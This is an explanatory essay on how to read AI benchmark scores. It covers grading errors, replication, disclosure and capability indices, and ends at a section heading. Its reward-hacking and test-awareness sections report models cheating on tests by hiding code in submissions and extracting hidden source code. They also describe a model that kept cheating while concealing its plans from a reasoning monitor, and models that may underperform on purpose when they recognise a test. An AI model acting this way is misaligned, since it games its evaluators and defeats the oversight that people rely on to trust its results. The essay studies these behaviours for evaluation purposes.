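A score can also mislead when every verdict is correct, because the scoring rule may not match what the reader needs. Co-Design Bench, released in October 2026 by researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities, asks models to modify existing applications. It has 273 tasks and 2,331 hidden criteria, or about 8.5 per task. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) gives two scores for each model, including these:

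| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

The first column might suggest that Astra usually gets most of the way and stumbles on a last detail. But the 26.4% of tasks that it completed account for 26.4 of its 69.9 points. On the others, it averaged

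$$\frac{69.9 - 26.4}{100 - 26.4} \approx 59\%$$

so a typical unfinished task was missing three or four of its eight or nine criteria. *BlenderWorld* (2026), which asks models to build 3D scenes from real-world references, found more near misses. Astra met every criterion on 94 of 223 tasks and missed exactly one on another 64. Forgiving one miss per task would raise its score from 42% to 71%.

Even one missed criterion can spoil the result. The French site menow.fr gives the example of a price that changes in a table but not in the total below it, so the customer gets the wrong bill even though nearly everything on the page is right. But a missed criterion may also be a trivial detail that a programmer can fix in a minute. Neither column shows how serious the miss was, so a reader has to look at which criteria the model missed.

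Partial credit is more useful when almost nothing passes, because a pass rate near zero can hide real differences between models. *GoldiBench* (2026) tests whether models can edit images by the right amount. Nine models took a set of generated tasks and a set of real ones. At the middle difficulty level, they fully passed only about 2% of either set, and their rankings by pass rate on the two sets were almost unrelated (a correlation of at most 0.07). With so few passes, luck could easily reorder them. When the researchers instead ranked the models by how close they came to the target, the correlation between the two sets was 0.78.

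A model can earn some partial credit without doing anything useful. If three of a task's ten criteria say that existing features must still work, the unmodified application scores 30%. Readers should look for the score of a solution that changes nothing. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a programming benchmark with 100 tasks and 512 separately tested requirements, that score is zero.

False failures distort scores more when a solution must meet every criterion to pass. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correctly met criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect solution to a task with 8.5 criteria will pass only $0.98^{8.5} = 84\%$ of the time. At a 5% error rate, it will pass 65% of the time. Error rates like these are too low to explain the whole fall in Astra's scores from 70% to 26%, but they might explain part of it.

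Co-Design Bench's scores are low partly because it favours requests from real sessions in which users had to rephrase their instructions or undo the model's changes. As menow.fr says, the results don't show how often AI fails in ordinary use.

### Graders that are models

Many evaluators use another language model to grade qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a website is pleasant to use, because human graders are slow and expensive. These model graders tend to give higher scores to long and confident answers, and when they compare two answers, the order in which the answers appear can change the result. They may also treat work as finished because the output includes a claim that it is, or mark a wrong answer as correct because they would make the same mistake as the tested model.

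OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a direct comparison between human engineers and AI agents as reviewers. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. Some of that gap may come from how the two reviews sorted tasks with several faults. But if the engineers were right, the agents were worst at noticing what a test had left out, which is the kind of fault that produces false passes.

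Reports often cite how often a model grader agrees with people as evidence that it is reliable. This is a poor measure when most answers are correct. If 90% of the answers are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful human 90% of the time and never catch a mistake. Readers need separate rates for false failures and false passes.

Checking only the failures isn't enough either. Suppose that a model had graded the invented email test, with its 168 passes and 32 failures. People recheck all 32 failures and find that eight were correct, which raises the score from 84% to 88%. They then recheck 40 of the passes and find that four were wrong. If 10% of all the passes were wrong, the corrected score is

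$$\frac{168 \times 0.9 + 8}{200} \approx 80\%$$

Only 40 passes were rechecked, so the share scored wrongly could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, which would put the corrected score between about 69% and 85%. Even so, the one-sided check moved the score in the wrong direction.

Co-Design Bench has the opposite imbalance. Its graders inspect the code and try the application in a browser, then a second checker reviews full and partial passes to catch features that only look real. This makes the passes more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct cases where the first grader rejected correct work.

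### Wrong or unfinished work that passes

Automatic tests also produce false passes, because they check only what their authors thought of. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites research in which repairs that passed SWE-bench's tests failed the developers' broader tests. A reader who suspects false passes can ask for the project's full set of tests to be run on a sample of the passes.

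A model may also pass a test despite causing harmful side effects. If it books the right meeting but deletes another, it will pass a test that checks only for the new entry. An evaluator can look for such gaps by adding an unwanted action to a passing solution and seeing whether the checker rejects it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audited the checkers for 87 tasks in two benchmarks of everyday and office software. The audit needed a separate harness for each benchmark, so this kind of audit takes considerable work.

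Before anyone uses a benchmark, its makers can test whether its grader accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. *SWE-Clar* confirmed that its tests accepted a reference solution and an equivalent one for every task, and rejected a solution with one requirement deliberately done wrong. That is better than most benchmarks, but the rejection test covered only 100 of the 512 requirements because it used one deliberate mistake per task. *AgentProofBench* (2026) extends the idea to graders for web tasks, and tests them on legitimate alternative solutions and several types of failure.

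Making a small change to a model's output is sometimes a better test than inspecting it closely. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra design mechanical parts on a computer and checked the results separately from Astra's own assessment. The researchers changed some dimensions by hand to see whether the rest of the part adjusted correctly, which is unlikely if the design only looks right.

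### Reward hacking and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The false passes described so far can happen by accident. In reward hacking, the model passes by exploiting the scoring. More capable models may be better at this, since finding a loophole is itself difficult. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's models became increasingly good at it.

METR (2026) couldn't reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon from a set of software tasks because it found so much cheating. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public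 model it had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on three. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the evaluator excludes those three tasks. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have solved none, some or all of the three. Its honest score would therefore be between 50% and 80%, provided that the evaluator caught every case of cheating and didn't mistake any honest attempt for cheating.

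Leaving out the cheating runs means assuming that the remaining tasks are representative. Sol's cheating left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for estimating a long time horizon. That is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting runs with cheating as failures is sensible for a headline score because it gives no credit for breaking the rules, but it can greatly understate what the model could have done without cheating. In Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored 32% if every run in which it looked up the fix had counted as a failure. It scored 73% once Cursor had restricted such lookups. Closing the loophole and rerunning the test is much more informative than arguing about how to count the old runs.

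METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own test, namely other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The cheating runs are also evidence of a capability, because a model that extracts hidden source code must be able to find it.

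Evaluators can detect reward hacking by reading the logs of successful runs, particularly surprising ones. Few people can check thousands of lines of code by hand, so OpenAI had a second model read the private reasoning of the model being tested, which often included an explicit plan to cheat. But when OpenAI trained a model not to produce such reasoning, it kept cheating without revealing the plan. A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore reassuring only if the developer hasn't trained the model to leave it out. METR praised OpenAI for refraining from that kind of training.

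### Gray Swan's comparison

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often models engage in reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

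If the scenarios count equally, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%. The gap between Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. The gap between Astra and Grok would require at least 13 scenarios, so it's much less likely to depend on a few unlucky choices of scenario.

These rates measure what the models tend to do in Gray Swan's scenarios, and readers can't subtract them from scores on other tests. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a high rate is a good reason to check a model's passes carefully, especially when comparing it with a model that rarely cheats. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops tests with Nvidia, although Nvidia's models were among the worst for reward hacking.

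### Models that recognise a test

A failure may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that something went wrong with the test. It may also be deliberate if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. This doesn't show that Sol underperformed, and its cheating suggests that it was trying to score well.

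Even a small chance of deliberate failure limits what failures can prove. Suppose that a capable model would succeed in 90% of honest runs, but that there is a 5% chance that it would hold back throughout the test. An incapable model always fails. The evidence that $n$ failures in a row provide for incapability is then

$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^n}$$

Two failures give odds of about 17 to 1, and a thousand give only 20 to 1. If the model couldn't be holding back, two failures would give 100 to 1. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the right figure for any real model. But whatever it is, it limits how far more runs of the same test can raise the odds.

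This problem doesn't affect successes, because a model can't produce a correct and original proof by pretending. A genuine pass remains good evidence of the capability. A low score becomes a weaker lower bound than usual, because the model may be pretending to be unable to do something it can do.

Evaluators can still learn from failures by testing the same skill in a setting where the model has no apparent reason to hold back, or by comparing its results with those of an earlier version. They can also look for odd patterns, such as failures on easy items alongside passes on hard ones. A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test is especially suspicious, since a model that didn't know the answers would do better by guessing. These checks can't rule out a consistent and careful pretence, but they make it less likely.

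In tests of how a model tends to behave, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simulation is closer to ordinary use than an artificial scenario is, but the result is evidence that Astra behaves better only if Astra didn't recognise the simulation and OpenAI's monitoring was equally good at catching both models.

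METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A figure like Astra's 0.8% is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The figure would be more reassuring if independent reviewers also found few hacks in the logs of Astra's everyday work, where there were fewer signs of a test.

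## Replication and what a report must disclose

Independent reviewers can read a model's logs only if someone kept them and will share them. Most other checks on a published score also depend on what the evaluator recorded and released. One important check is replication, which means obtaining a result again, but people use the word for several different tasks. Suppose someone doubts the 84% in the invented email test and asks a second team to check it.

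| What the second team does | What it keeps from the original | What a matching result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Rescores the 200 saved outputs | Threads, harness and outputs | A mistake in the grading or the arithmetic |
| Reruns the same test | Threads, harness and grader | A lucky batch of runs |
| Rebuilds the test from its description, with new threads of the same kind | The written description | A quirk of the original threads or code |
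| Tests the same ability with a different sort of item, such as transcripts of meetings | Only the definition of the ability | A score that depends on one style of test |

A matching result is stronger evidence when the second team reused less of the original evaluation, but a mismatch is then harder to explain. If rescoring the original outputs gives 79%, the two graders' pass counts differ by ten, and someone can read the disputed outputs. If the second team gets 60% on the meeting transcripts, the transcripts may be harder, the new harness may be worse, or the original score may have been too high.

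The tolerable gap between two scores also depends on the kind of replication. Chance alone could easily move the score by about 4 points in a rerun on the same 50 threads, and by about 11 in a test rebuilt with 50 new threads. A second score of 75% would therefore be alarming in a rerun, but chance could easily explain it in a rebuilt test.

### Obstacles to repeating a test

An evaluator trying to replicate a result may be unable to get the same model, because developers withdraw old versions and sometimes change the model offered under an existing name. Even the right version may run badly. NAAIMES warns that a provider may have compressed the model to save memory, set a shorter limit on its input or introduced a software bug, and that these problems may not be obvious from the average score. It advises evaluators to try a small set of items first and investigate any large gap from published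 results. This is sensible, but an evaluator who adjusts the harness until it reproduces the developer's score, and then stops looking for faults, no longer provides much of an independent check.

Models' outputs vary randomly, so a rerun won't match the original results exactly. Scores can vary even at temperature zero, partly because the provider's computers process requests in batches with other customers' requests. Outsiders need the owner's help to rerun a test whose items are private, and cost prevents many other reruns. One run of ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

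Saved outputs avoid most of these problems. A team can rescore them at little cost, even years after the developer has withdrawn the model, and the model adds no new randomness because the outputs are fixed.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-known attempt to rebuild a benchmark was in image recognition. In the ImageNet benchmark, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network beat other methods on it by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning. Researchers then used the same test images for years, and many suspected the best programs had become tuned to them.

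Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected new photographs from Flickr, asked paid workers which ones showed the named object, and chose 10,000 that workers had recognised about as often as the original images. Across a wide range of programs, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

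The ranking changed much less than the scores, so the old test had mostly ranked the programs correctly even though it overstated their accuracy. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, which means that programs with higher old scores tended to lose slightly less. If programs had been tuned to the old images, the most recent and heavily tuned ones should have lost the most.

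The likely reason for the fall is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues chose the images that workers recognised most reliably, the programs scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers had rated each photograph, so some unclear ones received good ratings by luck. The new candidates included more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more were selected this way. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

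So a careful team with a full description of the original procedure still accidentally built a harder test. A fall in accuracy on a rebuilt test is weak evidence against the original score unless the team has separately compared the difficulty of the two tests. The GSM1k team did this for its new arithmetic problems by giving people both the original and the new sets.

### Hardt on scores and rankings

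Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has studied why they drove progress anyway, and his explanation is that they are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. A score of 84% depends on details of the items that another team can't reproduce, but the finding that one model beats another often holds when the items change.

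That worked for ImageNet partly because researchers generally trained their programs on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include a lot of practice for popular tests. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner gave every model the same practice on a type of task before testing it. Newer models had seemed better than older ones trained with a similar amount of computing, but most of that advantage disappeared after the extra practice.

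Hardt's remedy makes the comparison fairer, but it requires access to train each model, which developers of closed models may not give. It also doesn't measure how good a model is now, including any benefit from practice, which is what a company that will use the model exactly as sold wants to know.

### Replications with language models

Rankings of language models can also change when researchers rerun the tests. In 2025, Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues reran published reasoning models with standard settings and many random seeds. Several teams had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. On small models, most of those gains were modest in the reruns. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better. The 2024 AIME contest, a popular test in this field, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer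 adds 3.3 percentage points. The repeat of Apple's puzzle experiments also confirmed only some of the original results.

Readers can often find two figures for the same model and test without waiting for a formal replication. Anthropic reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, and Artificial Analysis reports 60%. The difference is 2.1 points, and Anthropic tells readers to distrust differences of up to 3 points on such tests. Anthropic sells a rival model and might be expected to understate Astra's score, so the agreement is reassuring. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic had copied its figure from OpenAI, as companies often do in comparison tables. And if some of the benchmark's checks are wrong, both figures will be wrong in the same direction.

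In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

This finding is less serious than it sounds, because the threshold doesn't allow for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, two properly conducted runs will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time. But the finding does mean that readers shouldn't assume another organisation would get the same score as a published one.

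### Reporting the best results

Developers choose which results to publish. If two models are equally good overall and each narrowly leads on 10 of 20 benchmarks, either developer could publish only the ten that its model won, and every number would be true. An outsider who reran those ten tests might confirm all of them, but the replication wouldn't reveal the results that the developer left out.

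Developers can also choose which version of a model to report results for. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish results only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

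The highest-scoring of many versions will usually have been lucky as well as good. If 27 versions are equally good, the top score will on average be about 2 standard errors too high, which is 20 rating points if the standard error is 10. Singh and colleagues showed that luck mattered on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, and the copies received different ratings, with other models ranked between them.

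They also objected that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, training on a mix rich in Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but produced no such gain on the knowledge test MMLU. So companies with more of the data may be able to fit their models to the preferences of the site's voters.

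LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer could ask for private tests, that its policy was public, and that one company's decision to run more tests wasn't unfair to the others. It also disputed some of the data, including the share of openly available models. Its best point was that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of early luck on the score. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

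The reply is right about luck if the published rating is based mainly on new votes. Choosing the best of 27 versions is also a legitimate way to improve a product. But new votes don't remove the advantage of a version chosen to please these particular voters, and they don't help if customers get a different version. In April 2025 Meta announced a high rating for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and ranked second. The downloadable version later entered at 32nd.

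The best protection is to commit to a plan in advance. NAAIMES recommends a form of preregistration in which both the experiments and a draft of the report must be written and approved before the evaluator starts working with the model. The evaluator then has to publish the dull results too, or explain why they are missing.

### Releasing the result for each item

A table that shows which items each model passed on each run is among the most useful things an evaluator can publish. For the invented email test, it would need only 200 entries. Readers could use it to calculate the margin of error, see whether the model failed on the same threads each time, and remove faulty items and recalculate the score. They could also make paired comparisons between two models, which published totals don't allow. With such tables, readers could check in a few minutes whether GPT-6.2 Astra really beat Claude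 Opus 5 on spreadsheet tasks, or whether OpenAI's faulty programming problems helped one model more than another.

Checking whether a grader's pass marks are right requires the model's outputs and the grader's reasons, both of which NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep. It also tells them to label every log as debugging, tuning or final testing, so that nobody mixes them up later.

Publishing full outputs can spoil a benchmark, because an answer often reveals the question and may end up in another model's training data. In tests of dangerous knowledge, the outputs themselves may be dangerous. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold the pass-or-fail result for each item, which an evaluator can publish by item number without revealing the question. Outside reviewers can read a sample of the full logs in private.

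A shared format would make such tables much easier to use. Every Eval Ever, a community project, stores results for individual items as well as totals, and converts files from several common testing programs into its format. Reuel and colleagues drew their data from it.

### What a report should disclose

No single standard defines what a report must contain. The American draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, has a section on analysing and reporting results, but it is voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The NAAIMES guide still linked to it in July, and no final version seems to have appeared.

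The European Union's rules have more force. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025, *EvalCards*). Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. According to NAAIMES, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should follow from the test, carry over to real conditions, and hold up when someone repeats the work. But signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

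The checklist below combines the guidance with two similarly named proposals from researchers. EvalCards is a short form for a developer to fill in, and Evaluation Cards is a website that gathers existing results and shows readers what is missing.

| The report should state | A reader can then |
|---|---|
| What ability the test is meant to measure, and for what purpose | Compare the claim with the test |
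| The benchmark's version, any subset used, and the metric | Avoid comparing different tests with the same name |
| The exact model version, its provider, and whether safeguards were on | Find out whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| The prompts, harness, tools, reasoning effort and limits | Rerun the test |
| The number of items and runs, how they were combined, and the margin of error | Judge how much could be luck |
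| The grader, and how often people agreed with it | Estimate false passes and failures |
| Settings, model versions and benchmarks that were tried and left out | Allow for selection |
| Where to find the item results and logs, or who has seen them | Rescore the test, or ask someone who did |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and who could edit the report | Judge the evaluator's independence |
| Where to report an error, and who will respond | Get a mistake corrected |

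Most of this table comes from NAAIMES. The row on reporting errors comes from Dhar and colleagues, who want developers to publish deadlines for replying to reports. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record discarded settings, and the dispute over Chatbot Arena is a good reason to record discarded model versions and benchmarks too.

A report should name benchmarks precisely so that readers know which problems a score covers. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH", which a reader may take to cover the whole benchmark. The score comes from one set of problems within MATH-500, a smaller selection, as run by Artificial Analysis.

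The trial version of EvalCards has columns for the benchmark, metric and prompting, but none for the number of runs or the margin of error. The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards doesn't cover hardware, although memory limits alone can change a score by several points.

### How far current reports fall short

By the standard of the site Evaluation Cards, almost no published result gives enough detail for a rerun. The site requires only the temperature and maximum output length for ordinary benchmarks. For tests of agents, it also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. At least one required detail was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every test of agents lacked both the plan and the limits, although these probably matter most in such tests.

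Developers disclosed less than outsiders. On 180 combinations that both had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. The benchmarks' purpose, known weaknesses and other background details were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 fields the site looks for (10.7%), and none had a link to a preregistered plan.

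These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Reuel and colleagues collected many results automatically from leaderboards and shared databases, so they may have missed settings that a developer mentioned deep in a long system card. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature, so leaving it out is hardly a fault in the report. Still, a reader who looks up a score in the usual places will mostly find little information beyond the number.

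Dhar and colleagues searched every document they could find for three models. Even for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose far more than most, the researchers often had to look up other papers to learn which metric a score used. OLMo 2's safety result was a single average over six datasets, which could hide a very bad score on one of them. Qwen3's developer announced that training had covered 119 languages, which a reader might easily have taken as a claim about performance. Dhar and colleagues could establish from the benchmarks that 63 languages had been tested. In its announcement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no findings.

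Three models, all released by spring 2025, are too few to show what is typical now. The examples are most useful as a guide to what to look for. A report can state that a model was trained on something without establishing that it was tested on it, and can mention a review without disclosing what the reviewers found.

### Evidence that the public can't see

Sometimes an evaluator has the details but can't publish them. From August to October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the models' ability on well-defined tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to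 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to speed up.

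The second reason is serious if rapid progress is dangerous, as both organisations fear. But it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material would have helped a rival.

METR did negotiate some useful protections. It could say that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. Some reports with private evidence make this less clear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public hadn't seen.

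Some parts of the November study require more trust than others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can calculate something similar from public scores of released models. An earlier Anthropic system card had given 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. If Anthropic releases those models, others can test them to see whether the trend holds.

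The claim about what caused the acceleration is much harder to check. METR estimated that AI use caused about 80% of it, and stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic chose not to reveal the exact causes, so readers can do little except judge whether METR is competent and free to disagree with the company.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a later case that shows what an outsider with access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible.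 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR isn't completely independent of the companies it studies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back, which gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with these companies, even if it never softens its reports.

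Redaction need not always be heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. The report was about the risk of AI agents escaping control, and its evidence may have been less valuable to competitors.

When the evidence has to stay private, a second evaluator could examine it under the same terms, which would be equivalent to rescoring saved outputs. This would be especially useful for the November study, because METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. If a second group reached a similar figure without knowing the first one, readers would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone. Anthropic could also release the removed evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

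## From test scores to new tasks and real work

People can agree on a model's score and still know little about how it will do on tasks they haven't tested. A company that wants a model to reconcile its invoices, for example, will rarely find a benchmark of invoices, and certainly not one made from its own. To predict how a model will do on new tasks, researchers look for something those tasks share with the tested ones. They have tried basing predictions on the model's general strength, the abilities a task demands, and the time a skilled person would need to do it.

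### One scale for many benchmarks

Averaging benchmark scores is a poor way to compare models of different ages. Developers drop tests once they become too easy, so older and newer models have rarely taken the same ones, and a plain average would be higher for a model that took easier tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating the models' strength and the benchmarks' difficulty together. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

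$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\right)}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The inputs are the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks. A computer then looks for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that fit all these scores best, which is possible because enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

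Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, and a new model scores 73% on it. The equation puts the model at 150. The model should then score about 27% on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, if that benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness.

This prediction is accurate only to the extent that one number describes the model. Suppose two models both have an index of 150, but the first is at 155 in programming and 145 in writing, and the second is the reverse. On a writing benchmark with a difficulty of 150, the predicted score is 50% for both, but the first would actually score 38% and the second 62%. The index is therefore more useful for comparing generations of models than for choosing between two released around the same time.

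The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast progress appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but warns that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train for them. According to Infobae, METR similarly said that Anthropic's internal version of the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, against 14 points a year on Epoch's version since late 2024. The two figures are based on different benchmarks and periods, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI is progressing faster than the rest of the industry.

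A more basic objection, made in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), is that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. The paper argues that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" needs such a unit. Epoch's equation does give its points a fixed meaning in one sense, since ten more points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But going from 140 to 150 doesn't necessarily add as much usefulness as going from 150 to 160. This matters for claims that progress has become twice as fast, but not for the ranking of models.

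### Rating what a task demands

An overall index does not distinguish the demands of a hard physics question from those of a hard translation. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated individual test items on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and goes up to 5 or beyond.

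The researchers described every level of 18 scales, and GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks. They also used results from 15 models on the same items. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the items that were rated no higher on any other scale, plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, and read off the level at which it succeeded half the time. To predict success on a new item, GPT-4o rates the item on all 18 scales, and a statistical program trained on the model's earlier results estimates the model's chance of passing.

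In the invented email test, a thread in which someone writes "Tuesday at two works for everyone" would get low ratings on every scale. A thread in which a manager hints that she'd rather not meet before the budget is settled requires much more understanding of other people. If the model passes most items at level 2 on that scale and few at level 4, a company whose staff mostly hint should expect a score well below the 84% average, which can't show this difference on its own.

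The ratings also show what a benchmark requires. For example, one benchmark of civil-service exam questions is used to test logical reasoning, but it also requires a good deal of specialised knowledge.

Microsoft, whose research division took part in the work, reports that the predictions for GPT-4o were right about 88% of the time. That is less impressive if the model passes most items, because always predicting a pass would also be right most of the time. Better evidence is that the predictions stayed accurate on kinds of task left out of the training data, where methods that used only the items' text did worse.

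The approach has two serious weaknesses. A language model does the rating, and if it consistently underrates some kind of difficulty, the predictions will overestimate performance on every item of that kind. The scales also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. Most of the items were fairly short questions, so the results offer little guidance about a week-long job in which a model has to keep track of its own earlier decisions and recover from mistakes.

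### Measuring tasks by human working time

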